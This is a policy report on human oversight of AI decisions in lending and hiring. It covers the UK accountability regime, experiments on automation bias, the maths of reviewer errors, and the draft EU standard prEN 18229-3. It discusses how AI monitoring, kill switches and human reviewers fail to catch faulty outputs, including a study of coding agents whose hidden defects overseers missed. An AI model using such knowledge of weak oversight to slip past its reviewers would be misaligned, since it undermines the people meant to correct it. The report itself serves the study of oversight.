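In *Response to Consultation*, governance adviser Shankar S criticizes the twelve practices for listing inputs, such as a risk assessment or a monitoring process, without defining when an institution has good enough grounds to rely on the AI. A bank could adopt all twelve and still be unable to show that its safeguards were working when the model decided a particular loan. Devin, another respondent, finds the same gap in existing financial regulation.

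If a refused applicant complains, the bank can produce its AI policy and the minutes of the board meeting that approved it. Shankar S would want the bank to show which version of the model made the decision, that the limits were switched on, and that the tests had covered applicants like this one. The FSB could require each bank to have some evidence for each important use of AI, while letting the bank choose what that evidence is. The additions that Turner reports, including the one on documentation, do not obviously set such a requirement.

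Shankar S also objects that in several of the FSB's examples the AI itself controls when a person gets involved, as when Waymo's cars request help. Shankar S proposes checking whether the trigger for human attention, the information the person sees and the power to stop the system are each independent of the AI. The bank's hourly limit passes this check if separate software counts the approvals, but referring applications on which the model has low confidence does not.

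This test comes from Shankar S's own framework, which he is promoting, but it is useful even if a bank doesn't adopt the rest. It would also take little effort, because the bank can answer all three parts before launch.

MSP Advisory raises the more basic problem that the draft relies on accountability but never establishes who is accountable by name. UK law does establish this.

### How the Senior Managers Regime works

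Parliament created the Senior Managers Regime after the 2008 financial crisis, when regulators had struggled to hold senior bankers personally responsible for failures. It has applied to banks since 2016 and now covers most financial companies. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority, which is part of the Bank of England, enforce it in four steps:

1. A bank needs the regulators' approval before it appoints someone to a senior management role.
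2. The bank gives the regulators a statement of what that person is responsible for, and a map of how responsibilities fit together across the bank.
3. If the bank breaks a rule, the regulators look up who was responsible for that area. They can act against the manager if they show that he or she did not take reasonable steps to prevent the breach or stop it.
4. They can fine the manager, publish a criticism or ban him or her from the industry.

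The regime has no separate role for AI. Responsibility for a lending model could fall to the chief risk officer, the head of operations or the head of lending, so the statements need to make clear who is accountable for what.

A wrong decision by the model does not automatically make the chief risk officer liable. In the example, the regulators could act if the income error led the bank to break the rules on checking that borrowers can afford their loans. The chief risk officer could then cite the limit, the test results and the rehearsed shutdown as a defence, but that defence would be much weaker if they had ignored earlier warnings about the data supplier.

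A case from ordinary banking technology suggests how this might work. In 2018 the British bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer platform, and many could not use their accounts. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for failing to take reasonable steps to ensure that the bank properly supervised the supplier. An executive could be in a similar position if their bank buys its lending model from a software company. But the fine came five years after the failure and did not undo the harm to customers.

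### What accountability depends on

The Senior Managers Regime works only because UK regulators can investigate what happens inside a bank. They can demand documents, question staff and order an expert review at the bank's expense. The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026) draws partly on such supervisory work for its examples of good and poor practice. New York's DCWP, by contrast, had little evidence beyond employers' websites and complaints when it enforced the hiring law.

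Most industries that use AI have no comparable supervisor. A retailer could name an executive who answers for its hiring software, but nobody would approve the appointment, inspect the tests or ban the executive from retail. Naming the executive would be one more promise that outsiders cannot check. California's DMV and the state insurance regulators have some of the necessary powers, but only in their own industries.

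Close supervision does not guarantee good controls either. The survey described in American Banker's *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting* is discouraging for an approach that relies on shutdown. Sumeet Chabria, a consultant and former Bank of America executive, told the publication that a kill switch nobody has tested in production "isn't a control". A bank also has to decide who may use the switch, what should trigger it and what happens to customers afterwards. In Britain, Computer Weekly's *UK regulator publishes ‘landmark’ AI review* (2026) notes that the FCA's review of AI in retail finance followed complaints from MPs about regulators.

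Personal accountability is also poorly suited to failures that many banks share. If 20 banks use the same model, and each relies on the model's confidence score to call for a human, one flaw could disable oversight at all of them at once. Each bank's executive, judged individually, might have taken reasonable steps. Only an authority that sees all 20 banks could spot the pattern. In July 2026 the Bank of England was exploring a market-wide tool, according to Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns* (2026).

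Accountability also doesn't remove the need to define good oversight. Regulators must still decide whether the chief risk officer's steps were "reasonable", and without a shared standard they have to do so case by case, often after the harm has happened. An executive might well prefer to know in advance how often to test the model and how large a sample of refusals to check. The officials' case against requiring the same human role everywhere is strong, but it applies less well to common measures of whether oversight works.

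### The American approach

US bank regulators also prefer to match controls to risk. In their 2011 guidance on models, they asked banks for "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by informed, objective people with enough influence to change the model. This calls for human judgement in checking the model, much as at the British bank, without specifying whether anyone reviews individual loans. Devin reports that revised guidance still emphasises risk-based governance.

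Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, wants lighter regulation of low-risk uses of AI, according to Campbell (*Bowman*, 2026). She also chairs the FSB committee that received comments on the draft practices from GFMA (2026), a financial industry association. US regulators can fine or ban individual bankers, but the country has no general equivalent of the British statements of responsibility. So after a failure, regulators may first have to establish who was in charge of the model.

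### The six questions

The answers below are for the British bank in the example.

1. **Who reviews?** Nobody reviews individual loans before the decision. Staff who did not build the model test and monitor it, and the chief risk officer answers for the result.

2. **When?** Testing comes before launch and after each change, and the limits apply while the model runs. A person looks at a single case only after a refused applicant asks.

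3. **What share of cases?** A person examines none as a matter of routine. The FSB suggests spot checks for generative AI but sets no percentage.

4. **With what time and information?** The staff see test results, totals and alerts, and can take hours or days over them. These reveal a surge in approvals much more readily than 20 wrongful refusals.

5. **With what power?** The chief risk officer can tighten the limits or switch the model off, provided the switch works and the bank has something to replace the model with.

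6. **Who checks the reviewer, and who publishes the findings?** The FCA and the Prudential Regulation Authority can inspect the bank and punish the executive. They publish the penalties they impose, but usually keep the results of routine supervision confidential, so an applicant choosing between two banks still cannot tell which one oversees its model better.

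## Experiments on whether human reviewers catch AI errors

The FSB has warned that having a human present does not guarantee effective oversight. Experiments can test this because the researchers know which AI outputs are wrong and can count how many the reviewers catch. The results matter for any shared standard, because a rule that a person must approve every loan, for example, protects applicants only if people are good at spotting bad decisions.

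Reviewers can accept wrong outputs because of automation bias, or override correct ones because of algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is better than one's own judgement.

### The Joint Research Centre experiment

The European Commission's in-house science service, the Joint Research Centre, looked for both failures among 1,411 professionals in Italy and Germany, half of them in banking and half in human resources. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, describe how it worked:

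1. In February 2023, 528 members of the public played the applicants. They did as many sums as they could in five minutes, which stood in for performance in a job. They also received a loan of 100 units, which grew to 300, and decided how much to pay back.
2. The researchers trained AI models on the results to predict who would do well. A "fair" version used age, education, income and an interview score. A "generic" version also used gender and nationality, and it favoured men and Germans.
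3. That summer, each professional chose between two applicants 12 times. Of the professionals, 460 had no AI advice, 474 had advice from the fair AI and 477 had advice from the generic one.

The researchers told participants which kind of AI they had, and warned those with the generic version that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. They also paid each professional according to how well one of the chosen applicants had done.

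The warning made no visible difference, since participants followed the generic AI as often as the fair one. They followed neither closely. Even when the AI strongly preferred one applicant, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

The advice still affected who got the jobs and loans. Without AI, participants tended to favour women, although 51% had said they preferred male applicants. With the fair AI, this bias disappeared, but German participants still preferred German applicants. The generic AI shifted choices towards men and Germans. The conference paper on the experiment, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, describes the result as discrimination against women, but the breakdown in the full report shows such discrimination mainly among male professionals.

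Participants therefore picked up some of the AI's bias without gaining from its accuracy. Following the generic AI every time would have returned about 120 units per loan. Bankers who had its advice got back 110, and bankers without any AI got back 109, roughly what they would have earned by choosing at random.

Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that they observed algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. The professionals in their study rejected strong recommendations nearly half the time, so a regulator who judged oversight only by override rates might take them for careful reviewers.

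### What the professionals said about their companies

The researchers later interviewed 13 of the participants. Most put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. One who worked in finance in Germany said, "A bank is there to make money, not to help people." Another said a choice between applicants would depend on company policy. Most did not know whether their company had any organised way of preventing discrimination, especially by AI.

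Interviewees also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI and feedback on whether their decisions had turned out well. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Commission's own summary, recommends giving decision-makers data on their performance and possible biases.

The interviews point to a weakness in leaving oversight to companies. A reviewer who sides with the employer may catch errors that cost the lender money but let through profitable recommendations that treat applicants unfairly. Thirteen volunteers are too few to show how common this attitude is.

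The experiment also differed from real work. Participants saw six facts about each applicant instead of a CV, and they earned only about €4 to €6 on average from their choices. They made 12 choices without feedback, so they had little chance to learn when to trust the AI. Someone who has worked for months with a system that is nearly always right might well trust it too much. The AI's advantage may also be smaller than it looks, because the researchers did not test their models on a separate group of applicants.

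### Doctors who received wrong advice

Medical studies offer better evidence of automation bias. A trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, gave some doctors AI recommendations that contained errors and gave others error-free ones. All the doctors had taken AI training and could choose whether to use the advice. Those who received the errors were 14 percentage points less accurate, according to Qazi (2026) in *Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?* The trial had only 44 participants, according to DecenTrialz's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*. The comparison also mixes two effects, because a wrong suggestion can mislead a doctor and also takes the place of a correct one.

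*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, however, cites a simulation in which 223 health professionals were less accurate with mistaken AI recommendations than without AI. The paper adds that explanations of the AI's reasoning do not reliably help, and sometimes increase trust in a wrong answer.

Experience gives reviewers some protection against AI errors. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an older study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% and 46% correctly. A real product that was wrong this often would probably soon lose its users' trust, so the study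 is better evidence of how strong automation bias can be than of how often it does harm.

Companies may find it harder to get experienced reviewers. The World Economic Forum opinion piece *The oversight paradox* argues that people keep their expertise through practice, and that AI is taking over the work in which they gained it. It proposes regular practice without the AI system, as pilots practise flying without the autopilot.

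Radiologists can also rely too little on AI. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* summarises a talk by Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard Medical School about 227 radiologists who read chest X-rays. The AI outperformed 78% of them on one measure, but its help did not improve their average accuracy, because they gave its output too little weight.

Reviewers can also work hard and still miss errors. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw AI agents that wrote code. They ran tests and inspected the output, but never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Their confidence was about the same on every task, although their success at finding defects varied widely. If a company had judged these reviewers by files opened and minutes spent, they would have appeared diligent.

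### Trials in which people did better

*Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026) reports a clear improvement in diagnostic accuracy with AI assistance. The 97 participants, mostly kidney specialists, diagnosed difficult written cases. One group worked without AI. Participants in the other group wrote down their own diagnoses, saw suggestions from OpenAI's GPT-5 and could then revise their answers. An answer counted as right if the correct diagnosis was among the participant's top three.

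The doctors without AI were right 37.2% of the time, and those with AI 57.5%. In 178 answers the doctor was wrong at first and the AI was right, and doctors corrected 85 of these. Of 69 answers that were right at first, only one became wrong after a mistaken AI suggestion. This result is encouraging, but in many of the 69 cases the AI may have agreed with the doctor and so posed no danger.

Writing down an independent judgement first may have helped doctors to weigh the AI's suggestions, but the trial did not test this because it had no group that saw the AI's answer first. Participants with AI were right only 25.4% of the time before they saw its suggestions, well below the other group, perhaps because they tried less hard when they knew help was coming. The group without AI had no other reference material, which made the AI's help look more valuable.

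*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett et al., 2026) describes a trial with 70 clinicians in which the AI and the clinician each assessed the case. The AI then summarized where they agreed and disagreed and commented on both views. Clinicians averaged 85% when the AI gave its opinion first and 82% when they went first, compared with 75% using traditional resources. The difference between the two orders was not statistically significant, so setting out the disagreements may matter more than who goes first.

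The evidence on training is less clear. In *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, 60 doctors in Pakistan took a course on AI before the trial. Those with access to AI then scored 71.4%, against 42.6% for the others, according to Bentegeac and colleagues. Because every participant had taken the course, the difference measures the value of having AI, not of training. The later Pakistani trial shows that trained doctors can still follow bad AI advice.

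All these trials ask whether AI improves on people working alone. To justify human oversight, one also has to ask whether people improve on the AI working alone:

| Experiment | People alone | People with AI advice | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint Research Centre, lending (units repaid, generic AI) | 109 | 110 | 120 |
| Joint Research Centre, hiring (sums completed, generic AI) | 59 | 60 | 65 |
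| Kidney cases | 37.2% | 57.5% | 77.1% |
| *From Tool to Teammate* | 75% | 82–85% | 90% |

People with AI advice did not outperform the AI alone in any of these experiments, though the gap in *From Tool to Teammate* was not statistically significant. In the kidney trial, GPT-5 alone was wrong in about 22.9% of cases, and doctors who saw its suggestions were wrong in about 42.5%. Written cases favour the AI because someone has already gathered the relevant facts, whereas a doctor on a ward has to gather them first.

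People seem to add more when they have information the AI lacks. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) cites several systems in which AI agents performed better with human involvement than on their own. A user can tell an agent about preferences or changed circumstances that aren't in its instructions. Similarly, a loan officer may be more likely to improve on the lender's model by calling an applicant about a strange income figure than by rereading the data the model has already used.

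### When review adds errors

A reviewer who catches many errors can still make the results worse by changing correct outputs. Suppose an AI system decides 1,000 cases and gets 50 wrong. A reviewer who checks every case, catches 40% of the errors and wrongly changes 3% of the correct outputs would fix 20 errors and introduce 28 or 29 new ones.

- Without review, there are 50 errors.
- The reviewer corrects 20 of them and misses 30.
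- The reviewer also spoils 3% of the 950 correct outputs, or 28.5 on average.
- With review, there are 58.5 errors.

To break even, the reviewer would have to correct 28.5 of the 50 errors, a catch rate of 57%. In general, if the AI is wrong in a share *e* of cases and the reviewer wrongly changes a share *f* of the correct outputs, the break-even catch rate is *f* × (1 − *e*) ÷ *e*. With *f* at 3%, it rises steeply as the AI improves:

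| AI's error rate | Catch rate needed to break even |
|---|---|
| 20% | 12% |
| 10% | 27% |
| 5% | 57% |
| 3% | 97% |
| 2% | Impossible |

A company could therefore replace its AI with a better one, keep the same reviewers and find that they now introduce more errors than they correct. At an error rate of 2%, even a reviewer who caught all 20 errors in 1,000 cases would introduce about 29 new ones.

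The same reviewer can be useful if the company chooses the right cases for review. Suppose the software flags 100 of the 1,000 cases, and these contain 30 of the 50 errors. The reviewer corrects 12 errors and wrongly changes about two correct outputs, so the number of errors falls from 50 to about 40. Rajpurkar proposes a similar division for X-rays, with the AI reading the cases it is confident about and clinicians reading the rest. This works only if the AI's confidence is a good guide to its mistakes, and the EDPS warns that it often isn't.

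The calculation also weights all errors equally. If missing an error does ten times as much harm as changing a correct output, the reviewer who checks all 1,000 cases reduces the total harm by about a third, even though the number of errors goes up. This could be true of an insulin pump, where approving a dangerous dose is much worse than delaying a safe one. A standard could hardly set one catch rate for every use, but it could require companies to measure both how many errors reviewers catch and how many they introduce.

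### Green's argument against relying on reviewers

Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan's Ford School of Public Policy, thinks that rules on human oversight can do harm even when everyone follows them. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, which reached its final form in 2022, examined 41 such policies. The argument has three steps:

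1. The evidence suggests that people cannot do the oversight these policies ask of them.
2. The policies therefore make faulty or controversial algorithms look acceptable without fixing them. An agency that could not defend letting software decide alone can add a reviewer and go ahead.
3. When the software causes harm, the agency and the vendor can avoid responsibility because a person was supposed to catch the problem.

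Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to show, under Green's proposal, that it belongs in the decision at all and provide evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would then review the case through a democratic process, and the agency could not use the algorithm without approval. Under such a rule, before sending any Robodebt notices, the Australian government would have had to show that its staff could catch wrong ones.

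Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, cite Green's criticism but prefer to match the form of oversight to the risk. They would have people take part in medium- and high-risk decisions and monitor the system when the risk is low. This would save reviewers' time for the cases that matter most, but it does not answer Green's criticism, because assigning a reviewer to a dangerous system does not show that the reviewer can catch its errors.

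A better reply is that reviewers fail under particular conditions, which companies can change. In the Dagstuhl report by Langer and colleagues, Langer and Sterz argue that an overseer needs enough power over the system, access to the relevant information and fitting intentions. The seminar's participants also discussed measuring how well overseers detect and override wrong outputs. On this view, Green's first step is too general, but Green's demand for evidence still holds, because a company cannot know it has met the conditions without testing its reviewers.

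Others value human involvement for more than its accuracy. *Better together*, an article on the EU AI Act, links oversight to fairness, which it says includes accountability and empathy. An applicant may reasonably want to explain an unusual debt to a person, even if that person makes slightly more mistakes than the software. This is a good argument for letting people appeal to a human, but a weaker one for having somebody approve each file in 14 seconds, because the applicant never meets that person and gets no empathy from them.

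Green wrote about governments, and a private lender has no electorate to approve its software. But the lender could still produce the evidence Green asks for before telling customers that a human reviewer protects them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends training overseers on cases known to be wrong and ensuring that overriding the system does not hurt their careers. If the lender also tests its reviewers with AESIA's "forced errors", it should include correct decisions, because a reviewer who rejects everything will catch every error.

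## The draft European standard on human oversight

The European Union is trying to write some of the conditions for effective human oversight into a technical standard. A draft, prEN 18229-3, appeared in the summer of 2026. It is meant to turn Article 14 of the EU AI Act into requirements that a software company can build to and an inspector can check.

### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 covers high-risk AI systems. Some of these are safety components of products that EU law already regulates, such as lifts and medical devices. Others are standalone systems in fields such as biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains. Software that ranks job applicants or assesses a person's creditworthiness counts as high-risk, but a spam filter does not.

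The developer must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseer must be able to:

1. understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies
2. remain aware of automation bias
3. interpret the output correctly
4. decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output
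5. intervene while the system runs, or stop it so that it halts in a safe state.

*Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) calls this a "capability standard", because the law requires a person to be able to override the system, not to be present. The paper adds that a regulator can verify this ability no better than a client can. That seems too pessimistic, since a regulator can demand the developer's documents and test the system with planted errors, which few clients can do.

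According to VDE's *Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems* (2026), the developer can build oversight measures into the system, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. Article 26 requires the deployer to follow the developer's instructions and to assign oversight to competent, trained people with enough authority. In hiring, for example, the software vendor might build a button that reopens a rejected application, and the employer would have to assign somebody who knows when to press it.

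### Two ways to "remain aware"

Suppose two vendors sell employers software that ranks job applicants. One warns above every ranking that AI can make mistakes. The other places strong candidates near the bottom of test rankings, counts how many of them recruiters notice, and redesigns the screen if the number is low. Both can claim that their product enables recruiters to "remain aware" of automation bias.

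The first vendor spends almost nothing and may achieve almost nothing, since a warning made no visible difference in the Joint Research Centre's experiment. But an authority that wanted to penalise it would have to argue over what the Act means by "effectively overseen". Baum and Laux read the phrase as requiring more than a person who approves outputs without scrutiny. Their reading is reasonable, but it does not tell a vendor what evidence would be enough.

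The EU's usual solution is a harmonised standard. Since 1985, its product laws have set out "essential requirements" and left the technical detail to standards bodies, according to a European Commission reply to the European Ombudsman. Companies do not have to follow a harmonised standard, but once the EU's Official Journal cites it, a product that follows it is presumed to comply with the parts of the law the standard covers. The second vendor would then know in advance whether its test was good enough. If the standard required a test, the first vendor would find it harder to defend a printed warning.

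The presumption matters a great deal in hiring, where the vendor normally assesses its own product before selling it, with no outside inspector.

### Risks, reaction time and overload

The standard is meant for organisations in any sector that put AI systems on the market or into service. Its contents list, which the German standards body DIN publishes free as part of its *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), shows how the committee has divided up the subject.

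The main part, clause 5, starts with risk. The first steps are to identify risk scenarios (5.2.1) and to deal with the "reaction timeframe" (5.2.2). Which forms of oversight can work depends on the reaction time. At the lender, the system issues about a hundred more decisions while the supervisor works out what an alert means. The supervisor can still change those decisions if the system holds each loan offer for an hour, but not if an offer binds the lender as soon as it goes out.

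Clause 5.2.3 covers selecting and documenting measures, and clause 5.2.4 covers the "technical infeasibility of real-time human intervention". Manheim and Homewood give the example of the low-level control of a car's fuel injection, which runs too fast for any person to supervise, so engineers set strict limits beforehand. The word "technical" matters. A ranking of job applicants can wait for a recruiter, so a vendor could hardly call human intervention technically infeasible just because recruiters are expensive.

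Clause 5.2.5 deals with overload and conflict, and 5.2.6 with reviewing who has been given oversight duties. Overload is easy to create by accident. If software sends a recruiter 50 doubtful applications per vacancy and each takes three minutes, ten simultaneous vacancies mean 25 hours of work, and the recruiter will either fall behind or start skimming.

### Three classes of measure

Clause 5.3 divides oversight measures into three classes, which correspond to three of the lender's four arrangements:

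| Class in the draft | At the lender |
|---|---|
| Retrospective review (5.3.2) | An employee reads a 1% sample the next day |
| Alert-triggered intervention (5.3.3) | The system refers doubtful applications to a person |
| Continuous monitoring (5.3.4) | A supervisor watches a dashboard and can halt the system |

The fourth arrangement, in which a person approves every decision, has no class of its own. This fits Baum and Laux's view that an overseer is by definition on the loop, but it fits less well with AESIA's preference for a human in the loop. The experiments on tired and deferential reviewers make the committee's choice defensible. However, a company could then describe next-day checks as a recognised class of oversight, so much depends on how the standard ties the class to the risk.

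Clause 5.4 concerns measures that the developer leaves to the deployer. It covers the conditions for doing this, notifications and "limitations on residual risk", the risk that remains after other measures have been applied. This could become one of the most contested parts of the standard. A firm limit on residual risk would restrict how much a developer can leave to the deployer, which would partly address the complaint by the UK's Joint Committee on Human Rights about developers passing on liability.

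### Testing people and giving them controls

The draft standard has separate clauses on awareness of automation bias (5.5.1) and testing for it (5.5.2), so the committee has at least distinguished a printed warning from a test. Choosing how to test is hard. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes a choice between checklists, which are simple but may be ineffective, and experiments, which take a lot of resources because people oversee AI in so many different settings. A vendor can test its screen on 50 hired recruiters before launch, but it cannot easily test how a customer's recruiter will oversee the software after seeing it be right for six months.

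Clause 5.6 covers help with interpreting outputs and training material for overseers. Clause 5.7 then sets functional requirements for four kinds of intervention, whose names largely follow the wording of Article 14. In hiring, they could work like this:

- **Disregard:** the recruiter ignores the ranking and decides from the application itself.
- **Override:** the recruiter moves candidate 312 onto the interview list.
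- **Reverse:** the recruiter withdraws a rejection that has already gone out and reopens the application.
- **Safe state:** the software stops ranking and sends no more rejections, but still accepts applications, so that nobody misses the deadline because of the fault.

If hiring software lets recruiters override a candidate's rank but not reverse a rejection, they cannot correct a mistaken rejection they discover a day later. An off switch that also closes the application form would stop faulty rankings but prevent new candidates from applying.

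### Two reviewers for face recognition

The strictest rules concern remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance, for example by comparing camera images of faces with a database. Under Article 14(5), a deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national law can waive the second check in policing, migration, border control and asylum where lawmakers consider it disproportionate.

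Clause 5.8 of the draft has five parts on human review of identification outputs. The first concerns the "technical prevention of unreviewed identification outputs", so the software itself is supposed to enforce human review. The others cover the review process and its interface, the reviewers' independence, documentation, and the reviewers' competence.

A second reviewer must judge matches independently to be worth paying for. Suppose the system produces 100 wrong matches and each reviewer fails to notice 20 of them. If their mistakes are unrelated, about four wrong matches get past both. But if the second reviewer sees that the first has clicked "confirm" and simply agrees, all 20 get through. Hiding the first reviewer's answer from the second would help, although the same close resemblance may still fool both.

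### What the standard would change for a hiring tool

For example, hiring software might rank 500 applications, of which the recruiter reads the top 20. A vendor that wanted to follow the standard would have to settle several matters that it can now leave vague.

| Part of the draft | Choice the vendor faces | What the employer still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Reaction timeframe | How long the software holds a rejection before sending it | Whether a recruiter is free to use that time |
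| Class of measure | Samples, alerts, monitoring or a mixture | Whether to go further, for example by reading every application |
| Overload | How many alerts a recruiter can handle, and what happens to the rest | How many vacancies each recruiter has |
| Testing for automation bias | How to find out whether recruiters notice bad rankings | Whether to repeat the test on its own staff |
| Intervention functions | How a recruiter changes a rank or withdraws a rejection | Whether managers encourage or discourage it |

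The vendor might, for instance, hold all 480 rejections for one working day. At three minutes per file, reading them takes 24 hours of work, so one recruiter could read a third of them in that day and three recruiters could read them all. The delay makes human intervention possible, but only the employer can supply the recruiters.

This standard would be hard to extend to the right-hand column. The Commission asked for standards on the Act's requirements for high-risk systems and on developers' quality management, but not on Article 26, which contains the deployer's duties. Under the checklist it uses to assess standards, requirements should also concern the design and properties of the product, not a company's competence or resources. An employer could therefore buy a product that fully meets the standard and give its recruiter 14 seconds per application. The employer might well be breaking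 Article 26, but the standard would not define how.

The instructions for use, covered in clause 6.1, offer a way around this. Employers must follow them, so a vendor could require that a recruiter also read a sample of the low-ranked applications for each vacancy. But this would make the product more expensive to use than a rival's, so vendors have a reason to require little unless the standard specifies how demanding the instructions must be.

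Some employers may prefer to check only overall results. *Human oversight of AI systems*, by In Principle, describes software that decides pay rises, where the overseer checks that the results stay within a set level of parity instead of examining individual decisions. In hiring, this check would catch a ranking that favours men over women but miss an excellent candidate whom the software had wrongly ranked low.

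The contents list has no heading on the share of decisions a person should examine, on override rates or on publishing results. The EDPS's 2026 checklist on human oversight is a free alternative that covers some related topics. According to DLA Piper, it includes performance indicators, logs, appeals and an analysis of causes after a failure. It does not have the legal effect of a harmonised standard.

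### The timetable and its delays

In May 2023, before the Act was final, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two private European standards organisations, to draft the AI standards. Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, had about 200 experts from some 25 countries by May 2025, with more than 1,000 others at national level, according to a presentation by Hallensleben (2025).

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
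| April 2025 | The committee misses its first deadline |
| June 2025 | The Commission revises its request and sets a new deadline of August, which the committee also misses |
| October 2025 | CEN and CENELEC adopt emergency measures to speed up the work |
| March 2026 | Human oversight gets a separate part of the standard |
| July 2026 | The EU postpones the rules for high-risk systems; the oversight draft appears |
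| October 2026 | The Official Journal cites the first AI Act standard, on quality management |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring software, start to apply |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products start to apply |

The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, lists the missed deadlines. The quality of the drafts caused part of the delay. The Commission reviewed all of them in February 2025 and found problems with their level of detail, their scope and how they fitted together.

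The original plan was to cover human oversight in Part 1, with logging and transparency. The Serbian standards institute (ISS) registered a separate Part 3, *prSRPS EN 18229-3* (2026), on 11 March 2026, when it still covered transparency as well. The version released for comment covers only oversight. The British edition, BSI's *BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), appeared on 30 July, and DIN took comments in Germany until 7 October.

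National standards bodies must still cast weighted votes on the draft, and the committee must then work through their comments. CEN and CENELEC would normally hold a second, formal vote before publishing the standard, but the emergency measures allow them to skip it if the first vote is positive, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 11* (2025). After publication, the Commission assesses the text and decides whether to cite it in the Official Journal.

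The public enquiry on the quality management standard opened on 30 October 2025 (Smith, 2025, *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*), and the standard was cited almost a year later, on 14 October 2026. At the same pace, the oversight standard would be cited in mid-July 2027, leaving vendors of hiring software about four and a half months to adapt their products.

They cannot count on another delay if the standard is late. The July postponement came in the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that moved the date for stand-alone systems from 2 August 2026. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that the Commission had wanted to link the start of the rules to the readiness of the standards, but the final law has fixed dates. Systems on the market before the rules apply to them have a grace period, which can last until their design changes significantly. A vendor that launches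 its ranking software in November 2027 and does not significantly change the design could avoid Article 14 for years.

### Who writes the standard

In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman that a few large companies dominate the writing of AI standards. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations and make consultants disclose their clients.

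The Commission answered that the work needs technical knowledge from industry, and that companies will be the main users of the result. It also cited a March 2025 survey of the committee, in which civil society groups, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. Outsiders cannot check this, because the Commission holds no official statistics, the survey results are on a platform closed to the public, and the committee's code of conduct stops participants from revealing one another's affiliations without consent. The complainant asked about experts' clients because an "independent" expert could be a consultant to technology companies.

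Consumer groups and trade unions take part. The consumer organisation ANEC has experts in every working group, and a small business association leads the group on risk and quality management. EU grants pay for much of this. ANEC receives about €1.37 million a year for all its standards work, and the trade unions' confederation €366,000. But these organisations attend CEN committees as observers. Only national standards bodies vote, as a slide in CEN and CENELEC's *Training for newly appointed TB Officers* (2026) shows. The emergency measures included a request for small drafting groups of experts who were already active, which may have weakened these organisations' position further. A union with one specialist for several standards will struggle to keep up.

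The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) closed the case on 25 November. The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, found no maladministration and accepted that the Commission reviews the substance of the standards before approving them, but encouraged it to press the standards bodies for more transparency.

### Paying to read the rules

In Germany the draft on human oversight costs at least €105.20. A software company can easily afford that, but a rejected applicant or a small charity may not pay it just to find out whether a clause is worth commenting on. The OECD's *Making digital regulation work* (2025) has a section on "unjustifiable costs" in standardisation.

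The draft is easier to access than its price suggests. In Britain, BSI invites people to read and comment on it through its website, though the page shows only four comments. Anyone in a country with a CEN or CENELEC member can comment during the public enquiry, even if they don't belong to the national standards body, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 12* (2025).

The EU's Court of Justice has also improved access to finished standards. In March 2024 it ruled for Public.Resource.Org, a group founded by the open-access campaigner Carl Malamud, that harmonised standards form part of EU law and that an overriding public interest justifies disclosing them. The Commission accepts this for standards cited in the Official Journal. It refuses to apply the ruling to drafts, minutes and experts' contributions, which have no legal effect yet and which CEN and CENELEC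 have a commercial interest in protecting. This distinction is legally consistent, but it means the public has the clearest right to read a standard after the time for influencing it has passed.

### Value judgments in a technical committee

Engineers can estimate how many wrongful rejections will remain after a vendor has done its part and how long a person will wait before somebody corrects one, but deciding which numbers are acceptable involves a judgment about applicants' rights. In *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What “Fair” Means*, Napolitano (2026) criticizes the planned standard on bias on these grounds, since its interpretation of fairness will in effect shape what counts as compliance. Manheim and Homewood find it worrying that standards bodies have been left to define meaningful oversight.

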